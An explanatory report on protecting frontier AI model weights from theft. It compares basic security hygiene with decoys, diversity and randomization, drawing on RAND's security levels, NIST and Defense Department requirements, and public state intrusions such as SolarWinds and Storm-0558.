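# Deception and diversity versus basic security hygiene in protecting AI model weights

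## What are hygiene, deception and diversity, and why do they compete?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has the files containing them can run the model without its developer. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, therefore have to guard these files against criminals, dishonest employees and the intelligence services of large states. Their staff and time are limited, and security engineers disagree about what to do first. Many want to start with the basics, such as prompt software updates and tight control over who can log in to what. Others argue that a state's hackers will get past the basics anyway, so they want to spend early on decoys that reveal intruders, and on variety and unpredictability that make attacks harder to plan.

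### Weights and the steps of a theft

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization in the United States, interviewed 32 experts on weight theft and supplied much of the vocabulary that later work uses. Weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead author estimated that stealing the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

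A company can change a stolen password, but a developer has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. A copy works as well as the original and runs on the thief's own computers, where the developer cannot switch it off or see what it does. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. An alarm that goes off after the copy has left may help an investigation, but it does not undo the theft.

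A typical theft has three steps: entry, movement and removal. Entry means getting into a machine at the company, usually an unimportant one such as a laptop, through a software flaw, a stolen password, a bribed employee or a supplier with access. Movement means reaching a system that can read the weights, either by collecting more credentials and permissions or by finding a forgotten copy on a badly guarded server. Removal means getting the files out, over the network or on a physical drive. Frontier weights run to terabytes, but their size alone gives little protection, because an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours.

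Some thefts skip steps. A disgruntled engineer doesn't need to break in, and one who can already read the weights only needs a way to get them out. RAND's list of 38 attack methods also includes model extraction, in which an outsider who never enters the network tries to infer the weights from the model's answers to many queries.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to research know-how and reprints the definitions in full.

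| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical members | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, with less money but more access | SL3 |
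| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already has, which for a state includes hacking tools, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Security writers call this kind of attacker an advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning a skilled and well-funded group, usually a state, that keeps trying and adapts to the defense.

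The requirements rise steeply from level to level. A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern commercial products and cloud providers, and SL2 by applying the industry's usual good practice everywhere. At SL3, RAND assumes that the intruder has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. At SL4, the critical protections must be in hardware, because RAND no longer trusts software to provide them. At SL5, the weights, except those in production use, must be kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

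These are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than about the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND claims less for SL5 than for the lower levels (it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations) and considered it unattainable in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, wants to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first draft of the requirements.

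### Hygiene

Basic security hygiene means consistently applying practices that are not specific to AI: patching, access control with strong authentication, asset inventory, logging and network segmentation.

Patching means installing the fixes that software makers release, so it doesn't help against zero-days, which have no fix yet. It mainly hinders entry, though intruders also use old flaws to move between internal machines. RAND gives the example of a break-in at LastPass, which makes password software. It began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND's suggested deadlines get shorter with each level. Production systems get security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3.

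Access control decides which people and programs may use which systems. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its owner's work requires. Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, and strong authentication requires a physical security key as well as a password. A thief who has only the password then cannot log in. If a thief does take over an account, least privilege limits what they can reach from it, which slows their movement through the network.

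An asset inventory is a current list of the company's devices, software, accounts and, in this case, copies of the weights. It helps by making the other measures possible, since staff can't patch a server they have forgotten about. Stray copies of the weights are a concern because researchers may duplicate them onto a separate machine to get on with an experiment. RAND recommends that companies either make this impossible or search for such copies regularly. A good inventory removes easy ways for attackers to get into the network and shortcuts they could use to move through it.

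Logging records who did what and when. It doesn't block anything by itself, but it lets the defender notice an intruder moving through the systems or taking the weights, provided that somebody reads the logs or a program scans them for unusual activity. RAND recommends logs that can be added to but not edited, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. This mainly hinders an intruder's movement through the network. For example, an intruder on a laptop in the sales department should find no path to the training cluster.

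### Decoys, diversity and randomization

A decoy is a fake system, account or file with no legitimate use, so any contact with it suggests an intruder or a curious employee. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alert if anyone opens the files. Decoys work mostly during movement, while the intruder is exploring, but a fake weights file can also catch someone trying to collect the weights. RAND lists decoys at SL3 as honeypots and adds that many experts believe they are ineffective.

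A honeytoken is a piece of decoy data. The defender might leave a false password in a configuration file and wait for someone to try it. Honeytokens need no machines of their own, so they are easy to place in large numbers. They exploit the same habit, since an intruder in the movement step collects credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps", which are pieces of deliberate misinformation. If each recipient of a document gets a slightly different false detail, the detail in a leaked copy points to the person who leaked it.

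Diversity means using different technologies or suppliers, so that one flaw does not defeat every component. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, on every link between protected facilities. An intruder with a zero-day for one product would still have to get past the other. Diversity can make it harder for intruders to get in or to move around once inside, depending on where it is used.

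Randomization, also known as moving target defense, means changing addresses, locations or configurations unpredictably. A company might shuffle its servers' internal addresses every night, so that the addresses an intruder recorded last week no longer work. This makes it harder for intruders to move through the network, especially those who spend months on reconnaissance.

### Structural limits

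Another group of defenses limits what anyone on the network can do, including authorized staff. An egress limit restricts how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, so a file as large as the weights cannot get out quickly. Two-person approval requires a second employee to confirm a sensitive action, such as making a new copy of the weights, so a single stolen account or corrupt insider is not enough to carry it out. Both mainly hinder removal of the weights, and neither depends on anyone noticing the intruder.

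Such limits often surround a weight enclave, an isolated network segment that holds the weights and only the systems that must read them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes isolating whole facilities for running trained models behind data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

Segmentation lies on the border between hygiene and structural limits. Keeping a guest network from reaching the office network is ordinary good practice, and an enclave with one narrow, hardware-capped exit applies the same idea much more strictly. The boundary is unclear in the literature too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the phrase "security hygiene" for the first two of their five levels but list network segmentation at the third.

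### Five effects on an adversary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a vocabulary that helps distinguish the families. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a NIST draft on guarding sensitive but unclassified government data against APTs, lists five effects that a defense can have on an adversary: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. Redirecting an attack steers it away from what matters, and precluding it keeps it from happening or having any effect. Impeding an attack makes it slower or more expensive, limiting it reduces the damage, and exposing it brings it to the defender's attention.

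For decoys, Ross and Pillitteri list expose and limit. Oddly they leave out redirect, although they describe decoys as a way to deflect attacks from real systems. Extending the scheme to everything else takes some judgment, and a reasonable assignment looks like this:

| Defense | Step it mainly hinders | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Entry | Preclude |
| Access control | Entry, movement | Preclude, impede |
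| Asset inventory | Entry, movement | Preclude, through the other measures |
| Logging | Movement, removal | Expose |
| Segmentation | Movement | Impede, limit |
| Decoys and honeytokens | Movement | Expose, limit |
| Diversity | Entry, movement | Impede |
| Randomization | Movement | Impede, redirect |
| Egress limits | Removal | Impede, limit |
| Two-person approval | Removal | Preclude, impede |

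Patching and a fake weights file are poor substitutes for each other because patching can stop an attack without anyone learning of it, while the fake file stops nothing but may reveal an attack that got past every preventive control. Logging is the only hygiene measure whose main purpose is to expose attacks, but it requires picking out suspicious events from many legitimate ones, whereas a decoy gets almost no legitimate traffic. Ross and Pillitteri advise organizations to seek as broad a range of effects as they can, but they assume that organizations have already met the basic requirements these efforts build on.

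### What is scarce

If hygiene, deception and diversity serve different purposes, a developer could in principle use all three. In practice they compete for the same few resources, and money may be the easiest of these to find for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

Security engineers are harder to find. RAND allows for a security team of one person at SL1, but by SL3 it calls for at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, including someone with hands-on experience of state-level operations. According to an outsider's account in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team once consisted of two part-timers and took about two years to grow to a few dozen people. A decoy seems to need little work until it raises an alert and someone on the team has to work out whether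 a spy or a colleague's faulty script triggered it. Adding a second firewall supplier gives the same team a second set of updates to install.

Researchers' patience is also limited. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give full access to the weights and so fall short of SL3. Its experts argued heatedly over how many people should have such access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A security team that has just required everyone to carry a hardware key may meet resistance when it proposes another restriction.

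Management attention is similarly limited, and security teams need it for decisions they lack the authority to make. RAND's SL3 requires a senior executive to approve each new full copy of the weights, and SL4 requires leaders to rank leak prevention above other company goals.

Some security measures take years to put in place, and spending more later can't fully make up for a late start. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and security features in AI chips. A developer that wants such features has to talk to the chipmaker before the chip's design is final. Patching schedules and honeytokens can change within weeks, so a company that puts off everything except the basics can still add decoys quickly, but it may delay an enclave by years.

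### The two claims

The argument for putting hygiene first is that an intruder needs only one unpatched server or one forgotten copy of the weights, and a decoy elsewhere fixes neither. A team that cannot list its own machines or read its own logs will not know where to put a decoy or how to respond when one is triggered. On this view, every hour such a team spends on deception or extra suppliers is an hour not spent fixing weaknesses it already knows about.

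The argument for adopting deception and diversity early is that a state with zero-days, recruited insiders and years to work will get in even if patching is flawless. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so protecting them then depends on slowing the intruder down and detecting the intrusion in time. Hygiene is never finished, so a developer that waits for it to mature before planting its first decoy may be unable to detect intruders during the years when the theft happens.

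## Why do practitioners and standards put the basics first?

Practitioners who want the basics finished before anyone buys decoys or a second brand of firewall give three reasons. First, a decoy's alert is worthless if nobody can investigate it and remove the intruder. Second, the common ways into a network are also the cheapest to close, so the next dollar buys more security there. Third, the same people would run the decoys and fix the basics, so running decoys would leave them less time for the basics.

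For a given measure, one argument for putting the basics first can fail while others hold. Dependence is a serious problem for a fake server, but a much smaller one for a fake password. It hardly affects diversity, because a second encryption device keeps working even when no one is monitoring it.

### The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security

Robert M. Lee, co-founder of the security company Dragos, built a model of this basics-first order in *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015). The model sorts everything a defender might spend money on into five categories, arranged from left to right.

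| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Building and maintaining systems with security in mind | Patching, inventory, segmentation |
| Passive defense | Products that protect the network without constant human attention | Firewalls, antivirus software |
| Active defense | People who look for intruders inside the network and respond to them | An analyst tracing a strange login |
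| Intelligence | Gathering information about attackers | Studying which groups target AI companies |
| Offense | Acting against the attackers themselves | Usually a matter for governments |

According to New America's summary of *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015), work on the left side of the scale makes everything to its right easier, more useful and less expensive. A defender should therefore start on the left and get a proper return there "before allocating significant resources to the other categories".

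Lee gave his reasons earlier that year in *Threat Intelligence in an Active Cyber Defense (Part 1)* (2015), an article for Recorded Future. The article is about threat intelligence and doesn't discuss decoys as such, but its reasoning applies to them too. Lee argued that defenders first need to know what assets and data flows their network has, and to patch and configure them properly. They can't use firewalls and similar products well until they have done this, and active defense doesn't add much until they have done both. Lee called it "a losing struggle" to use threat intelligence without covering the basics. He also wrote a SANS Institute training course on active defense, so he had no obvious interest in telling people to put it off.

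Lee's position is milder than "basics first" suggests. He wrote that architecture and passive defenses will never be perfect, and that each organization has to work out when further spending on them is no longer worthwhile. The advice to hold back "significant resources" still allows small experiments.

Decoys and diversity fall at different points on the Sliding Scale. Lee defines passive defense as hardware or software that adds security without consistent input from personnel. A honeytoken fits that definition until it raises an alert. A fake research network in which analysts watch an intruder for weeks is active defense. Buying encryption devices from two suppliers is a decision about network design, so it belongs under architecture, at the far left of the scale. Someone who accepts the Sliding Scale therefore has a good reason to postpone the fake research network, a weaker reason to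 postpone honeytokens, and no general reason to postpone diversity.

### Dependence

Suppose an intruder is already inside. The chance that decoys stop the theft is roughly a product of three chances:

P(theft stopped) = P(intruder touches a decoy) × P(someone sees the alert) × P(the response comes in time)

If any factor is zero, the decoys stop nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 50, 90 and 20 percent, so decoys stop 9 percent of thefts. If the company plants enough decoys to raise the first factor to 90 percent, it stops about 16 percent. If it leaves the decoys alone and raises the chance of a timely response from 20 to 80 percent, it stops 36 percent. A company with a weak response team should therefore improve the team before it adds more decoys.

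Practitioners raised the same worry at a panel that Dark Reading covered in *Deception Technologies Have a Maturity Problem* (2023). Lewis Woodcock, who ran cyber operations at the shipping company Maersk, asked what an organization would do about the attacker once its decoy was triggered. Gonzalo Cuatrecasas, security chief of the industrial group Axel Johnson International, warned that users have to be ready to make decisions about things they did not know were there.

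How fast defenders must respond to a decoy alert depends on how close the intruder is to the weights. At one gigabit per second, a thief can copy about three terabytes between an alert at 2 a.m. and the start of the working day at 9. Reading the alert in the morning is too late if the decoy is a fake weights file next to the real weights, but it may be soon enough if the decoy is a fake password on a sales laptop and the intruder still needs weeks to reach the weights. A small team without a night shift can still benefit from decoys placed far from the weights, where an intruder is likely to find them early.

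The three common kinds of decoy differ a lot in what they need from the rest of the company. Ross and Pillitteri note that decoys need some isolation, so that malicious code aimed at them cannot spread to real systems. According to NIST's decoy control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings*, some uses may also call for legal advice beforehand. Woodcock advised that experience with threat intelligence makes decoys easier to run, and that the surroundings have to look real to an attacker. The table combines these points with the basic requirements of each kind.

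| Need | Honeytoken | Network decoy | Full decoy environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A fake cloud password in a configuration file | A fake file server on the office network | A fake research network with machines, users and documents |
| Knowledge of the network | A few places where an intruder would look, and a list of which token is where | An inventory good enough to tell the decoy's visitors apart from backup and scanning software | A detailed picture of how the real network looks and behaves |
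| Isolation | None, because there is no machine to take over | A barrier between the decoy and real systems | A strict barrier, with a check that it holds |
| People | One named person who receives the alert, and a deputy | Someone who can examine a machine and disconnect it | Analysts who watch the intruder and keep the fiction believable |
| Response | Cancel the real passwords stored nearby and check that machine | Find and quarantine the machine that made contact | Decide whether to watch the intruder or throw them out, with legal advice |

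Decoy tokens still depend on a few basics. Unless someone has recorded where each token was placed, defenders who receive an alert will know that an intruder is inside but not where. Someone also needs the authority to revoke passwords at night and disconnect a researcher's machine, or the person who gets the alert can only report it.

Diversity and randomization also depend on the basics, mostly on patching and inventory. Two firewalls from different suppliers add little protection if the company patches neither, because an intruder can then defeat both with published flaws. A company that changes its servers' addresses every night needs to know which programs rely on the old addresses, or those programs will stop working.

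### Marginal return

One argument for putting the basics first is that an extra dollar buys more security when spent on hygiene than on deception or diversity, as long as well-known holes that are cheap to fix remain open. The LastPass break-in fits this argument, since an update that had long been available would have closed the hole. But the benefit of closing one hole depends on whether the attacker will then try another.

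In this hypothetical, a company has ten possible ways in, each of which works 30 percent of the time if it's open and never if it's closed. A criminal tries one at random and moves on to another target if it fails, while a state tries all ten. The figures are invented, and real routes are not independent, but the contrast between the two columns does not depend on the exact values.

| Routes closed | Criminal gets in | State gets in |
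|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 97% |
| 1 | 27% | 96% |
| 5 | 15% | 83% |
| 6 | 12% | 76% |
| 8 | 6% | 51% |
| 9 | 3% | 30% |

Each route closed lowers the criminal's chance of success by three percentage points. For the state, closing the first route lowers it by about one point, and closing the ninth lowers it by 21. Half-finished hygiene is therefore a decent defense against criminals but a poor one against a state, because the large reductions in the state's chance come only with the last few fixes.

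Advocates of hygiene can argue from this that a company should keep going after closing five routes, because by then it has done much of the work but gained little protection against its most dangerous opponent, the state. Critics can answer that the tenth route may be one that no company can close, such as an employee who could be bribed. In that case, the state's chance of success never drops below 30 percent, even if the company closes the other nine.

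Decoys work whichever route the intruder took. The company that has closed five routes could add them next. If its response team is weak and the decoys stop 9 percent of thefts, the state's chance of success falls from 83 to 76 percent, the same as if the company closed one more route. If the team is good and the decoys stop 36 percent, the chance falls to 53 percent, which is nearly as good as closing three more. The better choice depends on how much money and work each option takes. Early on, when closing a route takes an afternoon of patching, hygiene is probably the better choice. Once closing the next route means rebuilding how researchers work, a handful of decoys could easily take less.

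Some people go much further and doubt that hygiene brings any useful return against serious opponents. In remarks published by the American Center for Democracy, a speaker who had spent 17 years at the FBI complained that governments and companies were fixated on monitoring and patching. He said this passive defense "will never work against serious cyber threats" and spoke of diminishing and even negative returns. In the model above, he would be right about a company that closes only a few routes but wrong about one that closes nearly all of them. Finding out how often states get past the second kind of company requires empirical evidence, which no model can provide.

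### Opportunity cost

Every new defense needs somebody to set it up, maintain it and respond when it malfunctions. *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation*, an article from a US Defense Department information center, describes how defenders accumulate products that they configure largely by hand and don't fully understand in combination. Some of these products add little security at an unacceptable cost, and some give attackers more to attack. A badly isolated decoy server could easily do the latter.

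At the Dark Reading panel, Debi Ashenden, a professor of cybersecurity at Adelaide University, said deception technology was very resource-intensive and relatively immature, with few good use cases and few customers willing to talk about their experience. The British government's later deception trials may help to fill that gap.

Most of the expense is staff. Staffing a single post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays. RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen at SL3, and one such post would take up over a sixth of a team of 24. A company needs that post with or without decoys, because somebody has to read the alerts from its ordinary logs. If it needed the post only for decoys, the argument from opportunity cost would be close to decisive. Only the additional work that decoys create should count against them,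 and for honeytokens that is small. If planting fifty of them takes one engineer two days, that is less than half a percent of the roughly 480 days a team of 24 works in a month.

Analysts who run a full decoy environment have to keep its fake users active and its fake documents current, which takes the kind of patient, skilled work that hygiene also needs. Diversity adds routine work too. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.1e*, a compliance vendor's guide to NIST's diversity requirement, acknowledges that a uniform set of products is cheaper to run and suggests varying only the components where variety is worth the cost.

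The argument also assumes that security engineers' time is what limits basic hygiene, which may often be wrong in an AI company. If researchers use a debugging tool that gives everyone on the project access to the weights, fixing that requires the research leads to agree and someone on their side to rewrite the tool. A security engineer can spend an afternoon planting honeytokens without delaying that work. But when one person has a long list of servers to patch, planting honeytokens takes time away from patching.

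### The case for planting honeytokens early

The fullest reply to the maturity argument is *Deception Should Not Be a Luxury Control* (2026), which O'Neil wrote on behalf of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. He argues that the usual view of deception is out of date, and compares deception to multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Companies once needed hardware tokens, their own servers and dedicated engineers to run it, so only large and mature ones did. Then employees got mobile phones and providers moved the service to the cloud, so a small firm can now switch it on in minutes.

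O'Neil thinks deception is going through the same change. The old requirements, such as dedicated detection engineers and finely tuned monitoring rules, applied to static networks where staff placed decoys by hand. Companies that run their systems in the cloud can create and replace decoys automatically, as they do the rest of their systems. He proposes that a company ask whether it uses a cloud environment rather than whether it is mature enough. If it does, he thinks it should assume that an attacker will eventually obtain a password, and design its decoys together with the rest of its detection.

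O'Neil has a product to sell and gives no figures on how often such decoys catch anyone, but part of his argument is sound. On detection alone, companies with weak security do gain the most. A decoy may be the only way to notice an intruder at a company where nobody reads the logs, whereas it adds little at a company whose monitoring already provides several. Honeytokens also produce few alerts, which suits a team that could not keep up with the output of a monitoring system.

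The comparison with multi-factor authentication is less convincing. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only the password without anyone having to respond, but a honeytoken stops an intruder only once a person acts on its alert, and a weak organization would probably act slowly. O'Neil writes that a company needs no large security operations team to benefit, which is plausible, but it still needs someone to respond to alerts.

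Automation can narrow this gap. A company could automatically suspend any account that uses a honeytoken, or cut the outbound connection of the network segment that holds the weights, without waiting for a human decision at 2 a.m. But a curious employee or a faulty script could then halt a training team's work, so management has to accept some false alarms in advance. The company can also only automate what it already controls centrally, so it still needs a little of the basic hygiene that the vendor argued it could skip.

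Neglecting basic security could make decoys more or less effective. Woodcock pointed out that an attacker can recognize a decoy if it is the only open server on an otherwise locked-down network. On a neglected network, a decoy server looks like all the others, but many real passwords are also exposed, and an intruder who finds one of those first may never touch the decoy.

The maturity argument is therefore fairly weak against honeytokens, provided a named person receives the alerts and can cancel passwords and disconnect machines without asking permission. The argument is stronger against network decoys and hard to rebut for full decoy environments.

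### NIST's order

US government standards follow a similar order for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), the sensitive government data that companies and universities hold. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 contains the foundational requirements, 110 of them in the edition that the Defense Department uses. Special Publication 800-172 adds enhanced requirements for information connected to critical programs or high-value assets, because NIST expects APTs to target such programs and assets.

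Ross and Pillitteri completed the third revision of the enhanced set in May 2026 and describe it as a supplement to SP 800-171. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counted 80 new requirements, many of them about suppliers. According to the consultancy Petronella Tech's guide, *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026), the set has a separate entry for decoys. Federal agencies choose the requirements they need and write them into contracts, and NIST does not expect them to choose every one.

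NIST made the order more explicit over time. NIST also described the 2021 edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, as a supplement, but its four fundamental assumptions do not include compliance with SP 800-171. In the public draft of September 2025, Ross and Pillitteri added the assumption that the requirements of SP 800-171 "have been satisfied to provide the foundational level of protection".

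NIST's wider catalog, SP 800-53, also places decoys outside the basics. It comes with baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. UpGuard's *SC-26*, a vendor's guide to the decoy control, notes that the control is in none of these baselines and that many organizations overlook it for that reason. The catalog includes randomness only as an optional enhancement, and in the text reproduced by Open Security Architecture, the organization chooses which techniques to use.

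So far this looks like an endorsement of hygiene first. But the draft also contains advice that the other side could quote. Ross and Pillitteri sort the enhanced requirements into three protection strategies:

- Penetration-resistant architecture gives an intruder fewer chances to get in and stay in.
- Damage-limiting operations help the defender detect a break-in and limit its effects, including the effects of one that nobody has detected.
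- Cyber resiliency is the ability to withstand an attack, recover from it and adapt.

They write that a selection should ideally be balanced across all three, and that choosing from only one could leave an organization with a lopsided response to an APT. They reason that an APT may get past established defenses "despite the best safeguards", and the defender then needs ways to detect, confuse and mislead it. They count decoys toward damage-limiting operations and cyber resiliency. An organization that spent everything on keeping intruders out would be ignoring this advice, even if it did so very well. Balance does not require decoys, though, since a good response team also limits damage.

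Ross and Pillitteri assume that the organizations they are writing for already meet all 110 foundational requirements in SP 800-171. They don't claim that decoys fail in organizations that have yet to do so, and they offer no experiment or case that would show it. Their assumption therefore gives no reason to expect a honeytoken to fail at an AI company that has met 80 of the requirements.

### The Defense Department's selection

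The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program has three levels for checking the security of companies that work for the department. According to the current text of the rule, the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has the 110 in SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 that the department picked from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172.

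Wiley Rein notes that a contractor must hold Level 2 certification before it can get Level 3. The department planned to phase in the requirements in the same order, starting with the two lower levels and waiting two years before requiring Level 3 in all applicable contracts.

The full list of 24 is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Model*.

| Subject | Number | What contractors must do |
|---|---|---|
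| Risk assessment | 7 | Use threat intelligence, hunt for intruders, review defenses every year, manage supplier risks |
| Configuration | 3 | Keep an automated inventory, find misconfigured or unauthorized components |
| System integrity | 3 | Verify critical software, cover or separate special equipment, feed threat information into detection |
| Access control | 2 | Admit only equipment the organization owns or issues, control transfers between security zones |
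| Identification | 2 | Authenticate machines, keep unknown ones off the network |
| Training | 2 | Teach staff about APTs and give them practical exercises |
| Incident response | 2 | Run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team deployable within 24 hours |
| Personnel | 1 | Protect systems if damaging information about a person with access turns up |
| Testing | 1 | Hire or assign people to attack the system at least once a year |
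| Isolation | 1 | Separate systems physically or logically |

The department's selection includes neither deception nor diversity, though the 2021 edition had requirements for both. Requirement 3.13.1e covered varying system components. *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e*, from The Art of Service, explains that 3.13.3e covered confusing and misleading adversaries, for instance with fake passwords. The department took only 3.13.4e, on isolation, from that part of the document. It also left out randomization, unless one counts the instruction to hunt for intruders at irregular intervals.

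The department chose from requirements that NIST had written with APTs in mind, and it made inventory, threat hunting, response and isolation compulsory while leaving deception and diversity optional. Advocates of hygiene can fairly cite this as decent evidence about priorities, but many of the 24 requirements go beyond basic hygiene. Continuous monitoring and threat hunting are meant to find intruders who have already got in, so the department evidently did not expect the first 110 requirements to keep everyone out.

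The selection is poor evidence that decoys don't work. The list doesn't explain why the department left them out, and it could have had reasons unrelated to effectiveness. One stated aim of the program is to make a large volume of assessments feasible with one consistent method. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* puts the average number of prime contractors at about 212,657, though only a fraction of them would ever need Level 3. An assessor can check an inventory against the machines in the building, but would find it much harder to judge whether a fake server would fool a foreign intelligence service. Attackers would also soon learn to recognize a decoy that every contractor had to install in the same way.

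According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department had previously relied on contractors' own word that they met SP 800-171. A customer that can't be sure its suppliers have done the basics should check those first, whatever decoys might add.

Unlike a typical contractor, an AI developer can concentrate on one asset that would fit on a few drives, knows roughly who wants it, and can tailor a decoy to that thief without having to satisfy an assessor. The department also drew its list from the 2021 edition and will need another round of rulemaking to adopt the 2026 one. For a company deciding when to start using decoys, the two requirements on incident response may be the most useful part of the list. A contractor that meets them already has round-the-clock monitoring and a team it can send out within a day, so it has paid for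 the expensive part of a decoy before planting one.

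## Do state intruders get past good hygiene anyway?

Nobody can count how often states break into companies that do the basics well, because the best operations never become known. But a few state intrusions are public in unusual detail, mostly because the victim or a government panel published an account. These accounts help show whether the intruder beat working defenses or used a gap that patching, access control, inventory, logging or segmentation should have closed.

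### Six intrusions on the public record

| Intrusion | How the intruder entered | Missing basic control | What detected it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds customers (2020), Russia | A tampered software update with a valid signature | None at entry, but many servers could connect freely to the internet | An alert at the security company FireEye about a new phone on an employee's login | Over eight months |
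| Storm-0558 at Microsoft (2023), China | Forged login tokens, made with a stolen signing key | Key replacement: the key dated from 2016 | A US State Department alert on mailbox logs | About one month |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft (2023–24), Russia | The guessed password of an old test account | Multi-factor authentication | Microsoft's security team, using mail and audit logs | About seven weeks |
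| MITRE's research network (2024), China | Two zero-days in a remote-access appliance | None at entry, but monitoring missed the intruder's later movement | MITRE's staff noticed suspicious activity | Over three months |
| Salt Typhoon at telecom carriers (public since 2024), China | Known flaws in network devices, stolen passwords | Patching and password protection | Varies by carrier, mostly not public | Over three years in one network |
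| BRICKSTORM campaign (2025), suspected Chinese group | Often unknown, because the logs had expired | Monitoring of network devices, long-term logs | Not public | 393 days on average |

Midnight Blizzard, Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon all benefited from basic security failures. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group in Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that the group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid attention, until one worked. That account was in a test environment and had no multi-factor authentication. An application left over from testing still had broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and the group used it to read the email of senior leaders and security staff. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the login. A good inventory would have revealed the forgotten application,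 and least privilege would have made it much less useful to the group.

The Storm-0558 intrusion is harder to judge. Microsoft's login system signs each user's token, a kind of digital pass, with a secret key, so anyone with the key can make passes for other people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after an outage and had no alarm for old ones. Another flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business mailboxes. The board called the intrusion preventable, but neither it nor Microsoft could establish how the group had obtained the key. Better hygiene would have made the stolen key useless, but we don't know whether it would have prevented the theft. A thief could copy model weights just as quietly, and the developer could not cancel the stolen copy the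 way Microsoft could cancel its key.

Salt Typhoon collected communications data from telephone and internet carriers. US and allied agencies wrote in a joint advisory in August 2025 that the intruders had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had seen no zero-days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident response company, describes a group whose activity generally matches Salt Typhoon's. After taking control of a carrier's network device, the group recorded the traffic passing through it, extracted passwords that old protocols send unencrypted, and used them to reach the next device. It also created its own administrator accounts. None of this required exotic capabilities, and basic hygiene would have blocked much of it.

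In the SolarWinds operation, patching delivered the attack. Russian intruders added hidden code to Orion, a network management product, while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it out, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Customers who were behind on their updates were not exposed.

Basic controls still helped after entry. In June 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralized the malicious code. CISA had seen this happen on some networks, but said such a block may not be practical everywhere.

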